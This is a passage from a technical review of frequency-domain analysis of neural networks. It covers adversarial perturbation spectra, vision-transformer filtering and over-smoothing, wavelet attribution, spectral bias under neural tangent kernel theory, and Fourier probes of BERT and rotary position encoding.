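Heat maps did help to show which frequencies make up adversarial perturbations, the small changes that an attacker computes to make a network fail. Yin and colleagues found that the perturbations were spread evenly over the spectrum for an ordinarily trained network and leaned towards low frequencies for an adversarially trained one. Many researchers had assumed that they lie mostly at high frequencies, and had proposed JPEG compression as a defence, but removing the high frequencies leaves plenty of other ways to attack.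 An attacker doesn't need to compute anything specific to the network either, because adding certain single waves of strength 24 cut accuracy on ImageNet below 10% while the objects stayed recognisable.

Heat maps are slow to compute, since every frequency needs its own run over the test images. Krishnamachari, Ng and Foo (2023), in *Fourier Sensitivity and Regularization of Computer Vision Models*, use the gradient instead, which lists how much the output changes for a slight change in each pixel. For a small $\varepsilon$, adding $\varepsilon U_{i,j}$ to an image changes the loss $L$ (the training measure of error) by about

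$$\varepsilon\,\langle \nabla L, U_{i,j}\rangle ,$$

so the DFT of a single gradient contains the sensitivity to every wave at once. The approximation holds only for slight changes, much weaker than the waves in a heat map. By this measure, networks were consistently sensitive to particular frequencies, which depended on the dataset, the training method and the architecture.

The trade-offs persist in newer models. *FastDINOv2* (2025) trains DINOv2, an image encoder that learns from unlabelled images, with a curriculum based on image frequency. The resulting heat map was better than the standard model's across much of the spectrum, by a wide margin at low-to-mid frequencies, but worse in a band of mid-to-high frequencies.

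### Critical-band masking

Psychologists used a similar method long before neural networks classified photographs. To find which frequencies interfere with hearing a tone, they mask the tone with noise from a limited band of frequencies and vary the band. *Spatial-frequency channels, shape bias, and adversarial robustness* (Subramanian, Sizikova and colleagues, 2023) applied the method to 14 people and 76 networks. All of them sorted the same photographs into 16 categories such as bear, chair and truck.

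The photographs were grey, with contrast reduced to 20%. Each had noise added at one of four strengths in one of seven octave-wide frequency bands. For each band, the team found the noise strength at which accuracy fell to 50%. They fitted a bell-shaped curve to the seven results and took its width at half height as the width of the observer's "channel", the range of frequencies in which noise disrupts recognition.

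The human channel was 1.00 octave wide, about the same as in earlier experiments with letters and gratings. The network channels ranged from 2.30 octaves, for a vision transformer called ViT-B, to 5.98, for an adversarially trained ResNet-50. Noise that is too coarse or too fine to affect people therefore still disrupts the networks. The 5.98 figure is only a rough estimate, because the centres of the seven bands span only six octaves and the fitted curve must extend beyond them.

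The team also compared channel width with shape bias. Shape bias is how often an observer classifies composite images, such as a cat's outline filled with elephant skin, by their shape. People do so 99% of the time, while most of the networks did so 10% to 20% of the time. Networks with narrower channels had more shape bias, and the width, centre and height of the channel together accounted for 51% of the variation in shape bias between networks.

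Subramanian and colleagues compared a series of ResNet-50 networks that differed only in the amount of adversarial training, and found that more training brought more robustness to attacks and a wider channel. For adversarial attacks, this is evidence against their suggestion that narrowing the channel might make networks more robust. It is unclear whether a narrow channel, though human-like, protects against every kind of image change.

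Masking and filtering can also give different results, as Subramanian and colleagues note is the case in people. This is a reason not to treat either method as a direct measurement of the frequencies an observer uses. Masking adds misleading noise to a frequency band, while filtering removes useful structure from it, and an observer may cope with one but not the other.

### Feature maps in vision transformers

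The experiments so far examine only a network's inputs and outputs. A vision transformer also has a spatial axis that can be analyzed inside the network, because it cuts the image into square patches and keeps one vector per patch from layer to layer. Taken across all patches, each coordinate of these vectors forms a small image, or feature map, arranged in the same order as the patches in the photograph. In every block of the network, self-attention replaces each patch's vector with a weighted average over all the patches, and a small network called an MLP then processes each patch separately. Residual connections add the input of each step back to its output.

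Park and Kim (2022), in *How Do Vision Transformers Work?*, took the two-dimensional DFT of the feature maps at each depth and computed

$$\Delta = \log A(\pi) - \log A(0),$$

where $A(\pi)$ is the amplitude at the highest frequency the grid can represent and $A(0)$ the amplitude at zero frequency. Self-attention almost always lowered $\Delta$ and the MLPs raised it. The exceptions were early layers, where self-attention raised it too. In ResNet, a convolutional network, the high frequencies grew. Park and Kim summarised this by calling self-attention a low-pass filter and convolution a high-pass filter. An average naturally smooths. An MLP can't compare patches, but its nonlinearity can create faster waves, in the way that squaring a wave of $k$ cycles produces one of $2k$ cycles.

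They then added noise in separate frequency bands to the input images. High-frequency noise hurt ResNet most, while low-frequency noise hurt the vision transformer most. *Improving Vision Transformers by Revisiting High-frequency Components* (2022) found a matching difference using filters. ViT-B did better than ResNet on low-pass filtered images and worse on high-pass filtered ones. *What do Vision Transformers Learn?* (2022) also reports that convolutional networks depend more on high-frequency texture than vision transformers do.

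Frequencies in a feature map are different from frequencies in the image. With 16-pixel patches, a 224×224-pixel image becomes a 14×14 grid, and the highest frequency that grid can represent is 7 cycles per image. Any finer texture fits inside a patch, so the network can only record it in the values of the patch's vector. A coordinate that means "this patch contains fur" will vary slowly over a furry animal, so it has a low frequency in the feature map even though fur has a high frequency in the image. Smoothing a feature map therefore doesn't necessarily remove information about fine detail in the image.

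#### Over-smoothing

Repeated averaging might eventually make all the patches alike, a problem known as over-smoothing. Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2022), in *Anti-Oversmoothing in Deep Vision Transformers via the Fourier Domain Analysis*, offered this as the reason why vision transformers soon stop improving as they get deeper. Let $A$ be the matrix of attention weights, which are positive and add up to one in each row, and let $z$ be a feature map. Their theorem states that

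$$\lim_{t\to\infty}\frac{\|\mathrm{HC}[A^t z]\|}{\|\mathrm{DC}[A^t z]\|}=0,$$

where DC is the average over all patches and HC is everything else. Take two patches with values 1 and 0, and let each keep 70% of its own value and take 30% of the other's. After one step the values are 0.7 and 0.3, and after two they are 0.58 and 0.42. The average stays at 0.5, and the difference shrinks to 40% of its size at every step.

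The Fourier language adds little here, because "high frequency" in this theorem means any departure from the average. Shuffling the patches would not change the result. The theorem does not show that attention weakens fast waves more than slow ones, which is what Park and Kim measured.

Wang, Zheng and colleagues argued that residual connections keep the differences between patches from vanishing but don't stop them from becoming more and more diluted. One of their remedies splits the attention matrix into an averaging part and a remainder, and lets the network learn how much to amplify the remainder. This and a similar remedy for feature maps improved accuracy by up to 1.1%.

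Dovonon, Bronstein and Kusner (2024), in *Setting the Record Straight on Transformer Oversmoothing*, showed that the dilution is not inevitable. The attention step also multiplies its result by learned weights before the residual connection adds the input back. If those weights are a single number $h$ in the two-patch example, one layer multiplies the average by $1+h$ and the difference by $1+0.4h$. With $h=0.5$ the factors are 1.5 and 1.2, so the patches become relatively more alike. With $h=-0.5$ they are 0.5 and 0.8, so the patches become relatively less alike. In a full network, the eigenvalues of the learned weight matrices take the place of $h$.

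Four networks trained on ImageNet became smoother with depth, as the older theory predicted. A small vision transformer trained on CIFAR images became less smooth, and a language model alternated between becoming smoother and less smooth. The theorem covers only a simplified network with the same attention and weights in every layer and no MLPs, so these measurements are better evidence about real models.

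#### What newer encoders show

Later comparisons focus more on training than on architecture. *HAFI-VLM* (2026) measured spectra layer by layer in three large vision transformers: DINOv2, CLIP (which learns by matching images to captions), and a model trained on class labels. The three profiles differed markedly. CLIP and DINOv2 have nearly the same architecture, so most of the difference between them probably comes from training. *Spec²R* (2026) compares DINO, the predecessor of DINOv2, with DeiT-III, which is trained on labels. In DINO, the feature maps follow the outlines of objects more closely with each layer, whereas DeiT-III progressively adds high-frequency variation that ignores those outlines. Retraining only DeiT-III's MLPs and final classifier restored the object outlines. The description "low-pass filter" therefore fits whole transformers poorly, even if it fits most of their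 attention layers.

Vision transformers can also retain fine detail, despite the smoothing. *Text Is Just Another Shot in Vision-Language Models* (2026) removed all image frequencies below 32 cycles per image and trained linear probes on the encoders' features for the filtered images, using 16 images per class. Averaged over 11 datasets, DINOv3, a newer model in the DINO family, reached 56.1% accuracy, which is 65% of its accuracy on unfiltered images. DINOv2 reached 49.5%, and the two encoders that learn from captions, SigLIP and CLIP, reached 44.7% and 36.7%. Only the probes were adapted to filtered images, because the encoders' weights stayed fixed.

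*Beyond Compression* (2026) found that linear probes recover an image's frequency content best from middle layers and less well towards the output. In DINOv2, the step that combines all the patches into one summary vector loses a significant amount of this content, mainly at low-to-mid frequencies. The paper describes its analysis as observational, so it doesn't show whether the lost content would have affected the model's answers.

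*Distillation Dynamics* (2025), a study of how one vision transformer can learn from another's features, applies the DFT across the channels at each position, a choice it calls unconventional. It interprets a spectrum with mostly low frequencies as a sign that the channels are highly correlated. This is the wrong axis for the transform because the order of the channels is arbitrary, and changing it would change the spectrum without changing the correlations.

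### Attribution in wavelet coordinates

Frequency-band experiments usually yield one number for a whole dataset. Attribution methods estimate which parts of a single image mattered for a single answer, usually as a heat map over the pixels. If the map highlights a dog's ear, it doesn't show whether the classifier used the ear's outline or the texture of its fur, because both occupy the same pixels. Wavelet coefficients separate the two, since each coefficient has both a position and a scale.

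CartoonX, which Kolek, Nguyen and colleagues (2021) introduced in *Cartoon Explanations of Image Classifiers*, searches for a small set of wavelet coefficients that keeps the classifier's output nearly the same. It then transforms those coefficients back into an image that looks like a simplified drawing, with smooth areas and a few sharp edges. *A Rate-Distortion Framework for Explaining Black-box Model Decisions* (2021) argues that such drawings are easier to interpret than the scattered dots that the same search produces with pixels. They are, but any small set of wavelet coefficients produces a cartoon-like image, so the look of the explanation is not evidence that the classifier relies on cartoon-like shapes. The better evidence is that CartoonX preserved the output more closely, with fewer coefficients, than earlier methods did.

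The wavelet scale attribution method (WCAM), from *Assessment of the Reliablity of a Model's Decision by Generalizing Attribution* by Kasmi and colleagues (2023), scores every region of the wavelet transform:

1. Take the wavelet transform of the image and lay a 28×28 grid over it.
2. Weaken the cells by random amounts, transform back, and run the classifier on the altered image. Repeat this many times.
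3. For each cell $i$, estimate the total Sobol index
$$S_i=\frac{\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{Var}(f\mid m_{\sim i})\big]}{\mathrm{Var}(f)},$$
where $f$ is the classifier's output and $m_{\sim i}$ stands for the settings of all the other cells.
4. Plot the indices by place and scale.

The index is the share of the output's variation that remains, on average, when only cell $i$ can still change. It includes the cell's interactions with others, so if a classifier needs both an outline and a texture, both get credit. The method takes a lot of computation because it needs $N(K+2)$ altered images for $K$ cells and $N$ random draws, or 786 per draw for the default grid. Like all masking methods, it also runs the classifier on images unlike its training images.

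A cheaper route is to differentiate the output with respect to the wavelet coefficients. *One Wave To Explain Them All* (2024) argues for wavelet attribution because the coefficients isolate edges and textures at different scales, which pixels don't. An image is a sum of wavelets $\psi_\lambda$ with coefficients $c_\lambda$, so for an orthogonal set of wavelets the chain rule gives

$$\frac{\partial f}{\partial c_\lambda}=\langle\nabla f,\psi_\lambda\rangle .$$

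The wavelet gradient is the wavelet transform of the pixel gradient. It arranges the same information by scale, which can make the information much easier to read, but it also keeps any faults in the pixel gradient.

One such fault arises when people try to make gradients tidier. Raw gradients of ReLU networks look noisy, and a popular remedy called SmoothGrad averages the gradient over many copies of the image with added Gaussian noise. With noise of standard deviation $\sigma$, that average is

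$$\mathbb{E}\big[\nabla f(x+\epsilon)\big]=\nabla (f\star g_\sigma)(x),$$

where $g_\sigma$ is the bell curve of the noise. This is the exact gradient of a different function, a blurred version of the network, and the blur is a low-pass filter on response frequency. At $\sigma=0.1$, a part of the output that oscillates with period 1 as the image changes keeps 82% of its strength, and one with period 0.2 keeps less than 1%. Raw gradients do the opposite, since differentiating a wave multiplies it by its frequency.

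*On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations* by Mehrpanah and colleagues (2025) studies this problem in general, using a measure called Expected Frequency for how much a network relies on high-frequency information. Many explanations rely on surrogate models, and the paper finds that these often create a significant "explanation gap" between the explanation and the real network. It proposes controlling the spectrum of the network itself so that its true gradients are smooth. The explanation is then faithful to the network, but the network has been altered to make it easier to explain.

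In *The Role of Frequency in Shaping Features from Artificial Vision Models*, Garity, Fel and colleagues (2024) took the DFT of attribution maps, some of them from SmoothGrad, for over 150 vision models. The maps of more accurate models had a larger share of their power at low frequencies, and they concluded that better models rely more on low-frequency features. But a map's spectrum mostly describes how finely the importance is scattered over the image. A model that uses fine fur texture all over a dog could produce one broad, smooth patch of importance, which would have most of its power at low frequencies.

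In their second experiment, which doesn't depend on attribution, they combined the Fourier amplitudes of one photograph with the phases of another and checked which photograph the model's answer matched. People mostly rely on the phases, which hold the positions of edges. More accurate models and models with more shape bias relied on the phases more often, but even the best reached only about half of human performance.

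## 2018 to 2026: low frequencies are learned first

Response frequency is the rate at which a network's output varies as its input varies. During training, a network usually fits the low-frequency parts of its target function before the high-frequency parts. Rahaman, Baratin and colleagues (2018), in *On the Spectral Bias of Neural Networks*, called this tendency spectral bias, and Xu and colleagues called it the frequency principle.

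### Experiments with a single input

When a network takes only one number as input, the DFT of the function it has learned is easy to compute. Rahaman and colleagues trained a six-layer ReLU network on a sum of ten waves,

$$\sum_{i=1}^{10} A_i \sin(2\pi k_i z+\varphi_i),\qquad k_i = 5, 10, \dots, 50,$$

sampled at 200 evenly spaced points between 0 and 1. With equal amplitudes $A_i$, the network fitted the lower frequencies first. In a second run the amplitudes rose from 0.1 for the slowest wave to 1 for the fastest, and the slow waves still came first, so the order doesn't simply follow the size of the waves.

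They then changed the weights of a trained network by small random amounts. This disrupted the high frequencies in its output much more than the low ones, which suggests that a network needs finely tuned weights to produce high frequencies.

Xu and colleagues trained a network to fit $\sin x+\sin 3x+\sin 5x$, sampled at 201 points. The network had one hidden layer of 8,000 neurons and used tanh, a smooth S-shaped curve, as its activation function. At each frequency, they divided the error by the target's strength at that frequency. This relative error fell very fast at frequency 1, much more slowly at 3 and most slowly at 5.

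The low-to-high order comes from the training process rather than the problem. Xu and colleagues solved Poisson's equation, a standard equation in physics, with both a network and the Jacobi method, a traditional technique that repeatedly updates each point from its neighbours. The network got the low frequencies right first, whereas the Jacobi method started with the high ones. Training the network briefly and then using its output as the starting point for the Jacobi method worked better than either method alone.

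### The neural tangent kernel

For very wide networks, the order of learning can be derived. Let $f(x)$ be the network's output, $\theta$ the list of its weights, and $e_j=f(x_j)-y_j$ the error on training example $j$. Gradient descent, the standard training method, moves all the weights a small step in the direction that reduces the error fastest. If the training loss is half the sum of the squared errors, a step of size $\eta$ changes the weights by

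$$\Delta\theta=-\eta\sum_j e_j\,\nabla_\theta f(x_j).$$

A small change in the weights changes the output on example $i$ by about $\langle\nabla_\theta f(x_i),\Delta\theta\rangle$, so

$$\Delta e_i\approx-\eta\sum_j K_{ij}\,e_j,\qquad K_{ij}=\langle\nabla_\theta f(x_i),\nabla_\theta f(x_j)\rangle .$$

The matrix $K$ is the neural tangent kernel (NTK). $K_{ij}$ measures how much a step that corrects example $j$ also moves the output on example $i$. Normally $K$ changes during training. In a very wide network, however, each weight barely moves, so $K$ stays close to its initial value and the same matrix governs the whole run. The error then splits into independent parts, one for each eigenvector $v_m$ of $K$ with eigenvalue $\lambda_m$:

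$$\langle v_m,e(t)\rangle\approx e^{-\eta\lambda_m t}\,\langle v_m,e(0)\rangle .$$

An example with two nearby training inputs shows why networks learn smooth functions faster. Nearby inputs have similar gradients, so suppose that $K$ has 1 on the diagonal and 0.8 elsewhere. Its eigenvectors are (1, 1), with eigenvalue 1.8, and (1, −1), with eigenvalue 0.2. If both outputs are too high, correcting one helps correct the other. If one is too high and the other too low, the corrections mostly cancel, and the error shrinks at a ninth of the rate.

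Cao, Fang and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Understanding the Spectral Bias of Deep Learning*, proved that training proceeds separately along each of the kernel's eigenfunctions (the continuous counterparts of eigenvectors), at a rate set by its eigenvalue. This result describes frequency only if the eigenfunctions are waves, as they are when the inputs are spread evenly around a circle. $K_{ij}$ then depends only on the angle between the two inputs, so $K$ is one of the shifted-row matrices whose eigenvectors are the Fourier waves.

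### Frequency 1 against frequency 10

Basri, Jacobs and colleagues (2019), in *The Convergence Rate of Neural Networks for Learned Functions of Different Frequencies*, calculated the eigenvalues for a ReLU network with one hidden layer. Up to a common factor, they are

$$\lambda_1=\frac1{\pi^2}+\frac18,\qquad \lambda_k=\frac{k^2+1}{\pi^2(k^2-1)^2}\ \ (k\text{ even}),\qquad \lambda_k=\frac1{\pi^2k^2}\ \ (k\ge3\text{ odd}).$$

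For large $k$ the eigenvalues fall as $1/k^2$, so the training time grows as $k^2$. This rule is accurate only between higher frequencies. From frequency 10 to 20, the exact formulas give a ratio of 4.09, close to the expected 4. From frequency 1 to 10, they give $\lambda_1\approx0.226$ and $\lambda_{10}\approx0.00104$, so the wave of frequency 10 takes about 217 times as long to learn, compared with the 100 times that the rule predicts. When the error at frequency 1 has fallen to 5% of its initial size, 98.6% of the error at frequency 10 remains.

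To test the $k^2$ rule, Basri and colleagues trained networks on one wave at a time and counted the passes through the data until the error fell to 5%. The number of passes grew as $k^{1.94}$ for both the shallow network and one with five hidden layers, and as $k^{2.11}$ for one with ten hidden layers and residual connections. These exponents are close to 2, even though the calculation behind the rule doesn't cover deep networks. They also trained a network on two waves together, which fitted frequency 4 after 50 passes but needed about 22,000 to fit frequency 14 as well. The rule predicts a gap of only a factor of 12, so it is a poor guide to training time on a mixture.

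The bias toward low frequencies is stronger when the input has more dimensions. On an ordinary sphere, the measured time to learn a frequency $k$ grew roughly as $k^3$, and Basri and colleagues expect about $k^d$ on a $d$-dimensional sphere. At $d=10$, doubling the frequency would multiply the time by about a thousand.

The same theory predicts an exception for networks whose neurons lack the learned constant usually added to their input. Without these constants, a one-hidden-layer ReLU network on the circle can't represent odd frequencies from 3 upwards, so it can learn $\cos4\theta$ but not $\cos3\theta$. Basri and colleagues got such a network to pass through 51 points of $\cos3\theta$ by fitting only its second layer. Between the points its output was badly wrong, because it had matched them with a mixture of even frequencies.

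### Fourier input features

A coordinate network takes the position of a pixel as input and returns the pixel's colour, so that the network itself stores the picture. Here image frequency and response frequency are the same thing, and spectral bias shows up as blur. Tancik, Srinivasan and colleagues (2020), in *Fourier Features Let Networks Learn High Frequency Functions in Low Dimensional Domains*, removed the blur by replacing the position $v$ with a list of sines and cosines:

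$$\gamma(v)=\big[a_1\cos(2\pi b_1v),\ a_1\sin(2\pi b_1v),\ \dots,\ a_m\cos(2\pi b_mv),\ a_m\sin(2\pi b_mv)\big].$$

The similarity between two transformed positions is

$$\langle\gamma(v),\gamma(v')\rangle=\sum_j a_j^2\cos\big(2\pi b_j(v-v')\big).$$

If a single linear layer followed the features, this sum would be the network's NTK, and the eigenvalue at frequency $b_j$ would be proportional to $a_j^2$. With equal amplitudes, the network would learn all these frequencies at the same speed. A deep network applies another function to the sum, which mixes the frequencies, but $a_j$ and $b_j$ still determine how quickly the eigenvalues fall.

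Tancik and colleagues tested this on a random one-dimensional function, using every eighth point for training (32 in all) and the rest for testing. They set $b_j=j$ and $a_j=1/j^p$. With only the lowest frequency as a feature, the high-frequency error barely shrank. Lowering $p$ strengthens the high-frequency features, and it made the training error fall faster. The test error was lowest at $p=1$. Below that, the network overfitted, because 32 points are too few to determine very high frequencies and the network produced spurious ones between the training points. The bias toward low frequencies can therefore be adjusted, and some of it was useful for this function.

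The choice of input features can reverse the order, so that a network learns higher frequencies before low ones. *Correlation flow governs learning at criticality* (2026) gives a simplified example in which the input features are waves with frequencies centred on a value $\mu$, and the network learns frequencies near $\mu$ first. It concludes that the general bias is towards the data's principal modes, the patterns along which the inputs vary most, and that these are slow waves only for some datasets and features.

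### Uneven data, activation functions and a changing kernel

If the inputs are concentrated on one part of the circle, the eigenfunctions needn't be Fourier waves. Kalvankar's master's thesis, *Training Dynamics of Overparameterized Neural Networks* (2026), describes later work by Basri and colleagues on this case. The eigenfunctions can oscillate in one region and be nearly flat elsewhere, and a network may learn finer detail sooner where the data are dense. As a result, a single ordering of frequencies for the whole function no longer describes training well.

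The shape of the data matters as well as their density. Rahaman and colleagues found that high frequencies become easier to learn when the inputs lie on a curve that follows a complicated path through a larger space. Suppose the curve zigzags between left and right 20 times, and each point is labeled "left" or "right" according to its side. The label alternates rapidly along the curve, but a slowly varying function of horizontal position can reproduce it.

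The activation function changes the strength of the bias. Xu and colleagues prove that in tanh networks with small weights, a lower frequency almost always has a larger effect on the gradient than a higher one. This is because tanh is smooth and contains very little high-frequency power. *Neural Spectral Bias and Conformal Correlators I* (2026) points out that ReLU has a kink, which makes sharp functions easier to build and weakens the bias. Other details of the model matter too. *Mathematical analysis of one-layer neural network with fixed biases* (2026) finds that a network whose additive constants don't change has resolved frequencies up to about the fourth root of $n$ after $n$ steps. Doubling the frequency therefore takes 16 times as many steps, compared with four times under the $k^2$ rule.

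Sinusoidal activation functions are now a standard way to reduce spectral bias in coordinate networks, according to *Spectral Bias Reduction in Local Gated ReLU Architectures* (2026). Another option is the Kolmogorov-Arnold network, which learns a separate one-variable function for each connection. *A Practitioner's Guide to Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks* (2025) collects evidence that these networks learn high frequencies more evenly, but that training can become less stable and more sensitive to noise. *FreIE* (2025) found spectral bias in both linear and nonlinear models for predicting time series. Changing the activation function can help in simple networks, but it didn't help in these models.

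Changing the optimiser doesn't necessarily remove the bias either. *On understanding and overcoming spectral biases of deep neural network learning methods* (2025), a review, reports that researchers have also seen it with quasi-Newton methods, which use estimates of the error's curvature to choose their steps. But correcting for the kernel's eigenvalues can work. In simulations of an infinitely wide network, Kalvankar took a set of low frequencies and divided the training signal at each one by that frequency's predicted eigenvalue. Those frequencies then converged at similar speeds, while frequencies outside the set hardly moved. This is good evidence that the eigenvalues cause the order in which frequencies are learned, at least where the kernel is fixed.

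In practical networks, the kernel changes during training because the weights move far enough to change the features the network computes. This is called feature learning. Kalvankar compared ordinary training with frozen-kernel training in networks with 128 to 1,024 hidden neurons. Ordinary training reached a lower error at widths of 128 and 256, but the frozen kernel did better at 1,024. During ordinary training, the kernel gained strength mostly at the lowest frequencies, and its eigenfunctions didn't move closer to Fourier waves. Feature learning therefore reinforced the bias toward low frequencies in this experiment, which covered only shallow networks with inputs on a circle.

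In a preliminary test with an attention block, the lowest-frequency of four waves still converged first, but the highest-frequency one eventually overtook the others. *Is the Frequency Principle always valid?* (Zhai, 2025) studies shallow ReLU networks on a sphere and also describes the principle as a tendency with exceptions. Some of these exceptions arise because Xu and colleagues track relative error, while Zhai compares the absolute speeds at which the errors fall. In the kernel theory, that absolute speed is $\eta\lambda_k$ times the remaining error. In the circle example, if the error at frequency 10 is more than 217 times as large as the error at frequency 1, it will therefore fall faster, even though the exponential law still holds.

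### Measuring response frequency with thousands of inputs

An image classifier has too many response frequencies to compute them all, so Xu and colleagues project the images onto one direction at a time. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, low frequencies converged first along the direction in which the images vary most, and the other directions they tried gave similar results.

Their second method covers all directions at once, but only coarsely:

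1. Replace each training image's label $y_i$ by a weighted average of the labels of all training images, with weight $\exp(-\|x_i-x_j\|^2/2\delta)$ for image $j$. This average is the low-frequency part, and whatever remains of the label is the high-frequency part.
2. Split the network's outputs in the same way.
3. Compare the relative errors of the two parts as training proceeds, and repeat for many values of $\delta$.

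The low-frequency error fell much faster than the high-frequency error in a fully connected network, a small convolutional network and the larger VGG16. In this test, "low frequency" means what an image's label has in common with the labels of images with similar pixel values. The result shows that networks learn the patterns similar images share before they learn the exceptions. This is a looser claim than saying that networks learn individual frequencies in order, from low to high.

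Rahaman and colleagues added noise in the form of a wave $\beta\sin(k\|x\|)$ to the labels of MNIST images from two classes, where $\|x\|$ is the length of the image's pixel vector. Low-frequency noise raised the error on held-out images with clean labels. The lowest error hardly changed when the noise was high-frequency, because the network fitted the true labels before the noise. The held-out error therefore dipped early and then rose. To check this explanation, they expressed the network's outputs as a sum of the eigenfunctions of a Gaussian similarity function, which resemble waves and can be sorted by frequency. In this representation, the network matched the clean labels after about 200 steps, when the held-out error was lowest.

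None of these methods directly measures image frequency. *Towards Combating Frequency Simplicity-biased Learning for Domain Generalization* (2024) warns that researchers often confuse image frequency with response frequency. Networks learn low response frequencies first, but which image frequencies a classifier learns first depends on the dataset.

### Does spectral bias explain generalisation?

Large networks can fit random labels perfectly, yet they usually do well on new examples when trained on real labels. Spectral bias may explain this. When many functions fit the training data, a network that learns low frequencies first should end up with a smooth one, and smooth functions tend to be accurate between the training points.

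The noise experiments support this, as does a test in which Basri and colleagues randomly changed half of the MNIST labels. Accuracy on correctly labelled test images first rose sharply, then fell as the network memorised the wrong labels. Random errors give similar images different labels, which adds high frequencies to the target. Stopping training early keeps the network from learning most of them.

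The clearest counterexample is the parity function. Its input is a list of numbers, each +1 or −1, and its output is their product. Changing any single entry flips the output, so the function has all its power at high frequencies. Xu and colleagues trained a network on 200 of the 1,024 possible lists of ten numbers, and it generalised badly. Aliasing introduced low frequencies into the 200 examples that are absent from the full function, and the network fitted these first. Spectral bias therefore helps only when low frequencies dominate the true function, as Xu and colleagues found for MNIST and CIFAR-10 along the directions they examined.

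*Spectral Bias in Practice* (Fridovich-Keil, Gontijo-Lopes and Roelofs, 2021) measured the frequencies of functions learned by modern image classifiers and confirmed on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet that low frequencies are learned first. However, changes that improved test accuracy on CIFAR-10 tended to produce functions with higher frequencies overall and lower frequencies only near the examples of each class. This makes sense because a classifier's output should stay constant within a class but can change sharply between classes. Ranking these networks by overall smoothness would therefore tend to favor the less accurate ones.

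*Neural Spectral Bias and Conformal Correlators I* calls spectral bias a partial explanation of generalisation, which seems right. The bias explains why networks fit real labels early and noise late. To explain why one architecture generalises better than another on the same photographs, someone would also have to show that their biases differ in ways that affect generalisation.

### The learned function and the circuit behind it

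Spectral bias describes the function that a network has learned, not the circuit of neurons that computes it. In the kernel derivation, each entry $K_{ij}$ is a sum of contributions from every weight in the network, and the individual contributions can't be recovered from the sum. Two very wide networks with the same kernel will therefore learn the same frequencies in the same order even if their internal wiring is different. To find out which neurons produce a given wave, a researcher has to test the neurons themselves, for example by ablation.

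The theory also applies only to inputs with a meaningful distance between them. Modular-arithmetic networks receive each number as a separate token, with nothing to mark 7 as a neighbour of 8, so the theory gives no reason to expect low frequencies among the key frequencies that grow during grokking.

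## 2020 to 2026: transforms across tokens, layers and neurons in language models

Since 2020, researchers have applied Fourier and wavelet transforms to language models along three ordered axes: the positions in a text, the layers of the model, and the steps at which it generates tokens. Besides an ordered axis, a study needs enough samples, a comparison with shuffled or random data, and a test that changes the pattern inside the model. Few studies so far meet all these conditions.

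### Filtering activations along a text

Tamkin, Jurafsky and Goodman (2020), in *Language Through a Prism*, studied BERT, a Google model that reads a whole passage at once and learns by filling in hidden words. Each of the 768 coordinates of its token vectors gives one number per token, so a text of 512 tokens yields 768 signals of 512 samples each. They rewrote each signal with the discrete cosine transform, a relative of the DFT that uses only cosines:

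$$f[k]=\sum_{n=0}^{N-1}x[n]\cos\!\left[\frac{\pi}{N}\Big(n+\tfrac12\Big)k\right].$$

They then filtered out all but one band and trained linear probes on the resulting vectors. The probes had to predict a token's part of speech, the type of utterance it belonged to in a conversation (such as an apology or a hedge), or the topic of the newsgroup post it came from.

| Band | Coefficients $k$ | Period in tokens | Task on which it was the best band |
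|---|---|---|---|
| High | 130–511 | 2–8 | Part of speech |
| Mid-high | 34–129 | 8–30 | None |
| Mid | 9–33 | 31–114 | Type of utterance |
| Mid-low | 2–8 | 128–512 | None |
| Low | 0–1 | 1,024, and the overall average | Topic |

The periods in the table come from the formula, in which wave $k$ completes a cycle every $2N/k$ tokens. Tamkin and colleagues list periods about a quarter as long. Their shortest is one token, but a wave sampled once per token must have a period of at least two tokens. The bands they labeled from "word" to "document" therefore correspond to longer stretches of text than they assumed.

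On unfiltered vectors, the probes reached 94.6% accuracy for part of speech, 41.8% for type of utterance and 28.9% for topic. Tamkin and colleagues reported single-band accuracies only in a bar chart. Compared with the unfiltered vectors, the high band did somewhat worse on part of speech, the mid band did about as well on type of utterance, and the low band did much better on topic.

Averaging can explain most of the topic result. The low band contains only the average over the text and one half-cycle of a very slow wave, so it gives all tokens in a post similar vectors. An average over hundreds of tokens naturally carries more information about the topic than a single token's vector, and shuffling the vectors wouldn't change that average. The high band also has an advantage, because it keeps 382 of the 512 coefficients. The utterance result is more informative, since the mid band has only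 25 coefficients and excludes the average. A comparison with shuffled vectors would show how much each result depends on word order, but the study doesn't include one.

Tamkin and colleagues also built the bands into BERT with a "prism layer", which divides the model's 768 units into five groups and restricts each group to one band. After 50,000 more training steps, accuracy on topics was 51.0%, against 32.2% for an ordinary BERT with the same extra training, and accuracy on utterances was 54.0%, against 47.1%. Accuracy on parts of speech fell slightly, from 95.9% to 94.4%. The low-frequency group alone reached 45.1% on topics but only 16.8% on parts of speech, while the high-frequency group reached 5.3% on topics and 84.1% on parts of speech. When the team hid a hundred consecutive tokens, the prism model also gave the correct words higher probabilities, so it was making more use of distant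 context. These results show that sorting information by timescale can be useful, but not that an ordinary BERT sorts it that way, because the designers imposed the bands.

### Rotary position encoding

Most current language models have frequencies built into their attention layers. Each layer has several attention heads, each of which computes a query vector $q$ and a key vector $k$ for every token. The score between two tokens is the dot product of one token's query with the other's key, and higher scores become larger attention weights. A plain dot product does not depend on the tokens' positions. The most common remedy, according to *Attention Mechanisms Through the Lens of Numerical Methods* (2026), is rotary position embeddings (RoPE), which split each query and key into pairs of coordinates and rotate every pair by an angle proportional to the token's position.

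When a query at position $i$ meets a key at position $j$, only the difference between their rotations matters. The score is

$$\sum_{m=1}^{d/2}\|q^{(m)}\|\,\|k^{(m)}\|\cos\big((j-i)\,g_m+\varphi_m\big),\qquad g_m=\theta^{-2(m-1)/d},$$

where $q^{(m)}$ and $k^{(m)}$ are the $m$-th pairs, $\varphi_m$ is the angle between them before rotation, $d$ is the number of coordinates and $\theta$ is a constant, often 10,000. As a function of distance, the score is a sum of waves. The designers fix the frequencies $g_m$, and training determines the amplitudes and phases. A wave with one of these frequencies in a head's scores is therefore no discovery, but its strength can be.

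Barbero, Vitvitskyi and colleagues (2024), in *Round and Round We Go! What makes Rotary Positional Encodings useful?*, examined which RoPE frequencies Google's open model Gemma 7B uses. Each of its attention heads has 128 frequencies, with periods from 6.3 to about 58,000 tokens. They proved that with random queries and keys the average attention score is zero at every distance, and that for any query and any chosen distance, some key gives a score that peaks at exactly that distance. Attention therefore need not fade with distance, although the inventors of RoPE had justified the method partly by saying that it does. It fades if all the waves start in phase at distance zero and then drift apart.

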